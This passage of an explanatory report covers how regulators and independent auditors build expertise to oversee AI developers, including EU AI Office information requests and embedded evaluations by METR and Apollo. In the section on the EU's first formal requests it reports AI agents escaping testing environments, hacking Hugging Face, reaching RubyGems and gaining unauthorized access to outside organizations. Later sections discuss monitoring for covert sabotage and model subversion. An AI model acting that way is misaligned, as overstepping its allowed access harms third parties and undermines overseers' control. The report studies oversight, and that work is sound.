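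### Evidence from American manufacturing

Cohen and Levinthal tested part of their theory in the 1990 paper, using data on American manufacturers. They took sales and research spending for 1975 to 1977 from the Federal Trade Commission, covering 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business. They combined these figures with a survey by Levin and colleagues, in which managers of research labs rated on a seven-point scale how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their line of business. The managers also rated outside sources of knowledge such as universities and suppliers.

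Cohen and Levinthal tested this indirectly, using research spending as a share of sales, because nobody had measured absorptive capacity or how hard it was to learn in each industry. They expected useful outside knowledge to lead firms to do more research of their own, especially when the knowledge was hard to absorb. They assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to absorb than applied science, because basic scientists do not have the firm's needs in mind.

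The results mostly matched the predictions. Cohen and Levinthal estimated one effect for the four basic sciences and another for the seven applied sciences. Each extra point of relevance was associated with research spending that was 0.189 percentage points of sales higher for a basic science and 0.080 lower for an applied science. This difference was statistically significant under all three of their estimation methods. Among outside sources, the effect on research spending was strongest for universities, followed by government labs, materials suppliers, and equipment suppliers. This was the predicted order, though not all of the gaps were statistically significant.

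Computer science was the exception among the applied fields, with an effect about as large as that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that the field had moved so fast over the previous two decades that firms needed more research just to keep up. They had already listed speed as one thing that makes learning difficult, because following a faster field takes a larger staff. This is their result closest to AI, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and it concerns only one field.

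Cohen and Levinthal also looked at leakage between competitors. A firm has less reason to do research if its rivals can copy the findings, but more reason if research helps it understand what leaks from them. In two of the four industries they could examine separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more knowledge leaked out. They say this was not a direct test of their model, and the result fell just short of statistical significance under one method.

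This evidence shows that firms spent money as if research helped them learn, but not whether they learned or how quickly. Industries close to basic science may have spent more because they had more to discover. The data also cover only one short period, and a test of lockout would have to follow firms for years after they stopped investing. The evidence is even weaker for regulators, because the reasoning applies only to organizations that set their own research budgets with profit in mind.

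Other studies come closer to measuring the benefit itself. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Adam Jaffe found that firms got more patents for each dollar of research when firms working on similar technology did a lot of research, and that firms with large research programmes of their own benefited most. Leahy and Neary list several later studies that support the theory, and find Wakelin's perhaps the most persuasive. She used one set of data to identify exporters that innovated and another to measure other firms' research, and found that the innovators' exports responded more to that research than other exporters' did. These results make the basic claim fairly believable for firms, but they concern patents and exports, which are very different from correct judgements about safety cases.

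*Regulatory Capacity* (2026) compares American regulation of gene therapies with that of connected and autonomous vehicles. In both cases, public bodies used several strategies to gain expertise, some of which resembled those of firms. They also used their own resources to help people outside the organization understand and use new knowledge, which is less typical of firms. The study calls this "convening" and "seeding". In the terms of the 1989 model, these regulators add to the pool of outside knowledge, which most firms take as given. Two cases can't show how much faster anyone learned as a result, but they do suggest that public bodies can gain expertise in a new technology.

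### When old expertise gets in the way

Existing knowledge can also slow learning. When a field changes its basic methods, experts in the old ones may cling to them, and newcomers with nothing to unlearn may get ahead. Cohen and Levinthal mention a possible example. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic parts, a number of firms left the industry. They take this as evidence that a firm without a background in the new technology cannot easily acquire one. But the firms that left knew a great deal about calculators, so the example also shows that long experience in an industry can be worth little when its underlying technology changes.

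Another study of programmers, *An Analysis of Novice Programmers Learning a Second Language* (Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 1992), helps to explain why. The participants knew some Pascal and were trying to learn another language. When the new language was less like Pascal, they tended to do better by working out a new plan for a program than by recalling a familiar one. Old solutions can therefore mislead people. But because all the participants knew some Pascal, the study does not show that complete beginners would have done better.

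Firm-level evidence doesn't favour newcomers much. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022), a study of an economy catching up with richer ones, found that mainly established firms benefited from knowledge produced elsewhere. But established firms that did no research of their own also benefited, and from a wider range of industries than those that did research, which doesn't fit easily with Cohen and Levinthal's theory. The study's explanation is that these firms build absorptive capacity in other ways. That may be right, but if absorptive capacity can come from almost anything, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

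Some existing knowledge does seem to slow new learning. An official who has spent five years refining a training-compute threshold has learned much that reasoning models made less useful, and may be slow to admit it. But the same official probably also knows how developers train models and how to tell a good experiment from a bad one, which a newcomer would still have to learn. A new testing body could well adapt faster than an old one if it hired people who had worked on reasoning models, but its advantage would come from their more relevant prior knowledge.

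The way an institution divides its work can make a new technology harder to assess. According to *Regulatory Capacity*, gene therapies fitted readily into the Food and Drug Administration's existing process for reviewing experimental drugs. Autonomous vehicles were harder to accommodate because American regulation treated drivers separately from vehicles and roads. An expert on licensing drivers and an expert on brakes may each know their subject thoroughly and still be unable to judge a vehicle that drives itself.

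### Learning after a public shock

Lockout also depends on the institution not noticing what it is missing, and a widely reported disaster is hard to overlook. A minister does not need to understand a model's architecture to see that an AI system has shut down a hospital. Cohen and Levinthal's account is consistent with this, because in it failure prompts less expert organizations to search. A large enough shock could also bring money and political support that years of expert warnings had not.

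A shock cannot supply the missing background. In the earlier example with β at 20, a body with 2 units of investigation has a z of about 11. If a scandal raises its investigation to 10 units, z rises to 43. This is a large improvement, but still less than half of what a body with 30 units learns in the same period. The calculation also assumes that the new staff are useful at once, whereas Cohen and Levinthal cite findings of considerable delays before new technical employees become part of a firm's work.

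Drug regulation shows that the law can change faster than an agency gains experience. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over new drugs in 1962, soon after the world learned that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. The agency built up much of its experience with conventional drugs over the following decades.

A shock also draws attention to one kind of failure. After a cyberattack carried out by AI agents, a regulator would hire security experts but might learn nothing about models that give patients dangerous advice. Some harms never produce a shock because they are spread thinly over many people, or because nobody traces them to an AI system. To find out what went wrong after a shock, a regulator without its own experts may have to rely on the company whose system failed.

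## How internal routines turn a finding into a decision

A finding has to pass through several people before it changes a decision, and each handover depends on a *routine*, a repeated procedure such as a weekly reading meeting or a rule about who signs what. Lewin, Massini and Peeters (2008), in *The Configuration of Internal and External Practiced Routines of Absorptive Capacity*, argue that absorptive capacity consists of such routines. External routines bring in knowledge by scanning the field and learning from partners, suppliers, customers and competitors. Internal routines produce new ideas, select which to pursue, spread knowledge between departments and update old practices.

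This view is attractive partly because an outsider can observe a routine directly but can't observe a "capacity" that way. The evidence for it is thin, because Lewin and colleagues illustrate their model with well-known companies such as 3M and Intel and do not look for companies that had the same routines and failed, so their cases show what a routine looks like without establishing that it works.

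### One finding, from journal to rulebook

Suppose a national regulator licenses medical software, including a dozen chatbots that advise patients. Several vendors have recently made their chatbots friendlier. Researchers publish the study that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which models fine-tuned to sound warm made more errors but scored about as well on benchmarks.

Someone at the regulator first has to come across the study and see that it matters. This takes a scanning routine, such as having staff take turns reading new papers, incident reports and complaints. Lewin and colleagues mention firms that make many cheap probes into possible futures, and technology companies that search patent applications to see what their rivals are doing. Scanning often fails because people filter out whatever seems outside their job. Managers at Intel had an unwritten sense of what belonged to the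 personal-computer business, and projects outside it got no money. If the regulator's staff see a chatbot's tone as a marketing matter, they will pass over the study without consciously deciding to.

The testers then need to check whether the effect occurs in the chatbots on the regulator's own list. They could ask the old and new versions of one product the same medical questions and compare the errors. A standing rule about how much checking is enough keeps this stage short. The design firm IDEO, for example, moves a prototype to the next phase only if it performs at least as well as what is already on the market. Without such a rule, testers may keep testing indefinitely, or managers may argue about every result afresh. If the rule requires too little checking, the regulator will act on a result that came from one odd product.

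Next, the result has to reach the case officers for those chatbots, and perhaps also their colleagues who license software for writing discharge letters. Companies use meetings, mass emails or a designated person for this. General Electric made its chief learning officer responsible for judging which ideas were worth copying and for spreading them. But the case officers may receive the result and still be unable to use it. Lewin and colleagues cite work by Szulanski and Winter, who found that a good practice often fails in the unit that receives it because nobody fully understands why it worked. They advise copying the practice exactly, getting it working, and only then adapting it. The testers should therefore send the case officers all their questions and their scoring method, rather than a one-line warning about friendly chatbots.

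A regulator might have to decide whether to make vendors retest a chatbot whenever they change its tone. Often nobody has to decide by a particular date, so the committee keeps postponing the decision and asking for more information. One remedy is to agree on a rule in advance. In the 1980s Intel allocated money, staff and space each year partly according to how each business's profit margin had changed, which helps to explain how it moved from memory chips to microprocessors. The regulator could similarly commit to reviewing a licence whenever errors on a fixed set of questions rise by, say, five percentage points. It would have to keep replacing the questions, because vendors would probably learn to do well on them.

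Finally, the regulator has to update its test for next time by adding a comparison of each chatbot before and after a change of tone. This stage is the easiest to skip, because the case looks closed once officials have dealt with the dozen chatbots. The American bank Banc One had a routine that made it harder to skip. When something went wrong in converting a newly acquired bank to Banc One's systems, staff turned the problem into a checkpoint and then into a task in the procedure for the next conversion. Past success can block this kind of updating, as in a competency trap. Staff can also follow a routine without knowing the reason for it, so they may keep running a test long after the reason has gone.

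### Gatekeepers and receptors

In Cohen and Levinthal's account, whether a regulator should leave the scanning of outside research to a central expert unit depends on how much its staff have in common with the outside experts. If most of the staff couldn't follow a machine-learning paper, they need a gatekeeper to read it and explain it to them. If outside research is close to their daily work, they can take it in directly, and a gatekeeper mainly saves them time.

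In a fast-moving field, though, a single gatekeeper may send news to the wrong place. An AI unit that read the study of warm models might forward it to the team for patient chatbots without realizing that it also matters for discharge letters. This is why Cohen and Levinthal prefer many "receptors" in such a field. The receptors are part of what Burns and Stalker call an *organic* structure, which suits problems that managers cannot divide among specialists in advance.

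Most case officers at AI regulators do not understand the technical language of AI research, so they need a gatekeeper to translate it, but the field moves too fast for a gatekeeper to manage alone. Cohen and Levinthal do not say what to do when both conditions hold. A sensible compromise might be to keep a central unit for translation and testing, and to place one or two people in every department who can read AI research about their own subject. This costs more than a central unit alone. It also takes longer to set up, because these people need considerable background knowledge when departments know very different things.

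Having people from more fields gather outside information also makes it harder for them to talk to one another. A nurse, a lawyer and an engineer may each notice something important and be unable to explain it to the other two. Cohen and Levinthal treat this as a trade-off, because a unit whose members have too much in common may dismiss anything it did not invent, a problem known as not-invented-here syndrome.

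For the medical regulator, diversity helps most with noticing the study, while a shared language is more useful for passing it on and deciding what to do. The regulator could get some of both by recruiting readers from many fields and giving them one short form for reporting findings. This suggestion extrapolates from research on industrial laboratories, where gatekeepers translated for other engineers and scientists. A regulator's gatekeepers often have to translate for lawyers and managers, which is presumably harder.

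In the European Union, one gatekeeper arrived late. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to raise an alert for the first ten months after the duties began.

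### Why faster testing may save little time

How long the whole process takes depends mostly on its slowest stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that the medical regulator takes 2 weeks to notice the study, 4 to test its chatbots, 6 to review the results and 26 to legally bind vendors to a new rule. Over those 38 weeks, about five record-setting models would appear at the recent pace of one new record on Epoch's index every seven or eight weeks.

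| Change | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the testing time | 36 weeks | 5% |
| Make testing instantaneous | 34 weeks | 11% |
| Halve the review time | 35 weeks | 8% |
| Halve the legal process | 25 weeks | 34% |

Better testing tools would do even less for a regulator with a backlog. If its lawyers can handle only one case at a time and each takes 26 weeks, they finish two a year. If testers send them four findings a year, the queue grows by two cases a year, and faster testing makes it grow faster. Each new finding then waits longer than the last, even though no department has slowed down. A real regulator's figures might be very different, and testing may well be the slowest stage for one that struggles to get access to models. A regulator would need to record how long each stage takes before deciding where to spend money.

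### The EU's first formal requests

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. About 40 of its staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

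Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions to the more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission approached developers who had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The informal approach was already proving difficult by March, when an official quoted in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, said larger providers were hesitant to share information.

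Companies must legally answer a formal request. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advised them to have technical documentation, the information they give to firms that build on their models, a copyright policy and the training-data summary ready. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, have further duties on evaluation, risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity. Mätzler says these providers received extra questions about those duties.

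What happens after a bad answer is clearer than what happens after a good one. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it directly. Much less is public about who reads the answers, how the readers compare them, and what leads to a decision.

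A second round of requests followed incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result.

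If Euronews is right, someone at the Office read the first documents closely enough to see what was missing, and outside experts then helped with the follow-up. Both are good signs for a body that had held its powers for only a few months. In its account published on 25 November, the Commission mentions no answers or decisions, so the later stages are still hard to judge.

Noticing incidents looks like a weak point. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public code repository. An office that relies on companies to report their own incidents will miss any they omit. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on the models, which may catch some of these.

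The decision may depend on a legal question that testing cannot answer. The AI Act mostly regulates products on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that a company is still testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties of advanced providers apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to her that a company can also say it has shut down the model in question and is using another. The regulator then has little left to restrict, so the question about changed practices is probably the most useful of the three.

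### Late technical standards

The last stage, changing the rule, can depend on bodies that the regulator does not control. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as robustness and human oversight, and technical standards are supposed to turn these into specific steps that companies can follow. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to let delayed AI standards skip the final formal vote if they pass the earlier vote that follows a public enquiry.

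The delay then contributed to a change in the law. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, according to a European Commission document. The Commission proposed amending the Act after consultations in 2025 revealed what it called "implementation challenges", including the missing standards. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 8 July 2026, 25 days before the first of the original deadlines.

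This delay can occur even when everyone involved keeps up with AI. Standards committees work by consensus, and experts who all know the latest research can still disagree about how many errors a CV-sorting program should be allowed to make. A regulator that needs the standard has to wait for the committee to agree, however quickly its own staff learn.

### The case for slow procedure

Consultation, appeal and reasoned decisions take time, but they also catch mistakes. The medical regulator's testers might have used an outdated version of a chatbot, or questions that no patient would ask. The vendor would probably notice such an error first. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which governs cases that may end in a fine, a provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can ask for access to the documents behind them. The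 provider usually knows more about its model than the regulator does, so the regulator can also learn from the response.

Having to give reasons protects officials from pressure. They will find it harder to drop a case after a phone call from a company if somebody has to write down why, and a court or a journalist may later read the explanation. It also protects companies from officials who want to look tough after a scandal. Consultation brings in people whom neither side would have thought to ask. The Commission consulted on the draft implementing act itself, as the law firm CMS noted at the time.

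These protections are weaker in practice than on paper. Large developers can afford to answer every consultation and patients' groups usually can't, so consultation can increase industry pressure as well as limit it. A vendor whose product stays on sale during a case also has little reason to hurry. The right of reply need not take long, since its 21 days are only 3 of the 26 weeks in the illustration. A real regulator that took half a year should check how much of the remaining time went on drafting, sign-offs and waiting, which offer less protection.

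### Overlapping and provisional steps

The Commission can do some of the work before there is a case. The implementing act allows it to keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint them without a new selection procedure. The Commission can also use its investigative powers before opening formal proceedings.

Other steps can overlap. If the medical regulator's lawyers started when testing ended, instead of waiting for the review, the total would fall from 38 weeks to 32, and the vendor could still reply to the findings. Some drafting would be wasted whenever the review overturned the test result. Starting the legal work when testing starts would fit the 10 weeks of testing and review inside the 26 weeks of legal process and cut the total to 28 weeks, but this is too optimistic because a vendor cannot reply to findings that do not exist yet.

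In urgent cases a regulator can act first and complete the procedure afterwards. Where there is a risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding of infringement. With a one-week emergency review, the medical regulator could suspend a chatbot in week 7 and still take until week 38 to make its final decision. The vendor would keep every right it had before, but it would lose money if the preliminary finding was wrong. If one in five such findings turned out to be wrong, a fifth of suspended vendors would have lost up to 31 weeks of sales for nothing. That loss may be justified when patients could die, but not when a chatbot gives slightly worse advice about hay fever. Setting an expiry date on the suspension and moving the case to the front of the queue would reduce the loss.

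A regulator can also decide sooner if it can revisit the decision later. The Commission may reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The second ground could matter more for AI, because a correct decision about a model may become wrong within months.

The regulator's own tests need much lighter procedural safeguards than its orders do. Adding a comparison of friendly and neutral chatbots to its test set imposes no duty on vendors, so the regulator could start trialing the comparison in week 6, as soon as the first results are in.

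## What outside auditors can learn from AI developers

An outside auditor with expert staff and quick procedures can still learn slowly, because the developer decides what the auditor sees and what it may publish. The EU's AI Office can demand documents by law, but most AI auditors work under agreements that developers enter voluntarily. In the learning model, a developer that discloses little keeps θ low for everyone else.

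To judge whether a developer's monitoring would catch an AI agent quietly sabotaging the company's research, an auditor needs access to the monitoring records, including cases the monitors missed. The auditor must also be able to interpret those records, for example to tell an accident from deliberate sabotage, and needs permission to share what it finds. If a company gives auditors broad access but rarely lets them share their findings, a few outsiders become well informed while regulators and other auditors learn little.

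Outside auditors can test a model without the developer's help if anyone can download its weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out with no company involvement. But downloaded weights don't come with training records or incident logs.

### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started on these terms. Anthropic has given the six team members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal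 tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

In the role Amodei described, embedded evaluators are to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess *alignment*, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. They are to examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. These terms are better than the earlier ones for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, but each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

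Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor has a defined scope and access to the internal resources that scope requires. Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

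The terms of Apollo's work with OpenAI are public in unusual detail, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide unreleased models, *checkpoints* (copies saved partway through training), relevant training data, flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers.

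OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours but could slow Apollo down, because a researcher's informal remark may be the quickest way to find out what went wrong in a training run.

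METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run but cannot choose a different run. A further assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes all four agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

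The difference between a defined scope and general access matters most for problems that nobody expected. An assessor with a defined scope can examine a known question thoroughly, but one with general access can also notice that a different question is more important. However, a defined scope makes it easier for readers to see what the assessor left out, and six people with general access to a large company could spend months deciding where to look.

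### METR's reviews of one risk report

In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, with very different access for each. The report's section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several less severe kinds of misalignment.

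Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They call the review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to it before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

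The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the alignment training and safeguards that Anthropic's report also relied on. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Twenty days after the review appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which the review did not cover.

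After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a skilled outside expert with only the public report would probably have overrated the monitoring. Now that she knows the reviewers' conclusion, she can lower her estimate, but without the examples she can't tell what kind of behaviour the monitors miss, or include it in a test of another company's system.

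The other review had far more resources. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

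METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the reviewers. They agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

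The public and private versions of the report also gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5.

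Permission to publish evidence was a bigger obstacle here than access to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence.

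That reading is uncertain. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. One measure showed capability scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, and more access would not necessarily have shown which.

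METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could notice that one company has solved a monitoring problem that the other still has. Such comparisons could be among the most useful things an auditor learns, but they are hard to publish if each company wants to keep information from its competitors.

### Knowing the client and staying independent

As an auditor spends more time working with a company, it learns where the company keeps its records and which managers give straight answers, but it may also come to trust those managers too much. Researchers have studied this trade-off in financial auditing mostly by comparing the quality of accounts with the auditor's *tenure*, the number of years it has worked for the client.

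*Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality accounts when an audit firm had been in place for two or three years than when it had been there for four to eight, and no decline at nine years or more. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared American companies cited for fraud between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. It found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's tenure, and found no evidence that it was more likely after a long one.

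A company in trouble may change its auditor, though, and that alone could make new auditors look bad. Italy provides a better test because its listed companies had to replace their audit firm after nine years whether or not anything was wrong. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year. Even so, the quality of earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

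Individual auditors may need replacing sooner than their firms do. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) examined Australian companies in 1995, when partners could stay with a client indefinitely. Partners who had stayed more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. American law now requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years but lets the firm stay. This keeps much of the firm's knowledge of the client while breaking up the personal relationship.

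The same arrangement seems sensible for AI evaluators, but the timing from accounting does not apply. Reasoning models have existed for little more than two years, so an evaluator that needed three years to learn its client would have spent that time on systems the client has since replaced. Knowledge of how a company runs its tests and who can override them should last longer than knowledge of any model. The accounting results also depend on rough measures, such as unusual patterns in reported profits. And auditors can check many of the figures against bank statements and invoices, while AI evaluators have no evidence that solid for checking a claim that a model has no hidden goals.

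Amodei chose resident bank examiners as the comparison. At the largest American banks, government supervisors follow the bank all year, often from offices inside it. More supervision seems to help. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size in districts that have bigger banks. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and steadier profits, and did not grow more slowly. However, the study measured supervisors' attention, so it cannot show that their location matters.

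Stationing examiners inside a bank also has dangers. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to review what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report, based on interviews, described staff who deferred too much to the banks. One interviewee had seen colleagues begin to adopt a bank's point of view within three weeks. This evidence comes from interviews at one institution after a crisis, but it suggests that a five-year limit on postings may come too late to prevent capture.

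Unlike METR, bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send them away. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR has. METR has one advantage over examiners in that it can publish its conclusions, while they must keep most of their findings secret.

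METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that the board member joined after the investigation. METR takes no funding from the leading labs.

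These connections may well help METR understand what it sees, because few people have trained frontier models outside the companies that build them. They aren't evidence that METR was lenient with anyone, and its October review was unflattering. But a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators could accept a similar rule without much difficulty.

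### More audits than auditors

Demand for AI audits is about to grow quickly. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors will check are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

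An auditor can start work without those standards, as METR did, but it then has to agree with its client on what counts as passing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord's general wording makes the omission easy to confirm.

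Illinois has given auditors more time to prepare, about a year and a half. A law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. At the recent pace, about seven record-setting models would appear across the industry between one audit and the next. Desai describes a new service from the organizations AICPA and AIUC that retests AI agents every quarter, which would reduce the number of record-setting models between tests to one or two.

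METR's study of research speed took about 28 person-weeks and covered only one question. Repeating it at all six companies would take 165 person-weeks, or between three and four years of one person's work. Giving each company a permanent team of six would take only 36 people, but very few people outside the developers can do this work. The companies also need similar people for the internal safety teams they have promised to set up by the same deadline.

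Funding for AI evaluation is growing faster than standards are developing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, while METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture could train many more evaluators than a nonprofit can, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which is in tension with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on the company they evaluate. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already test AI for clients, but Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and miss, for example, how much a model's responses vary from prompt to prompt.

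### A clearinghouse for AI audits

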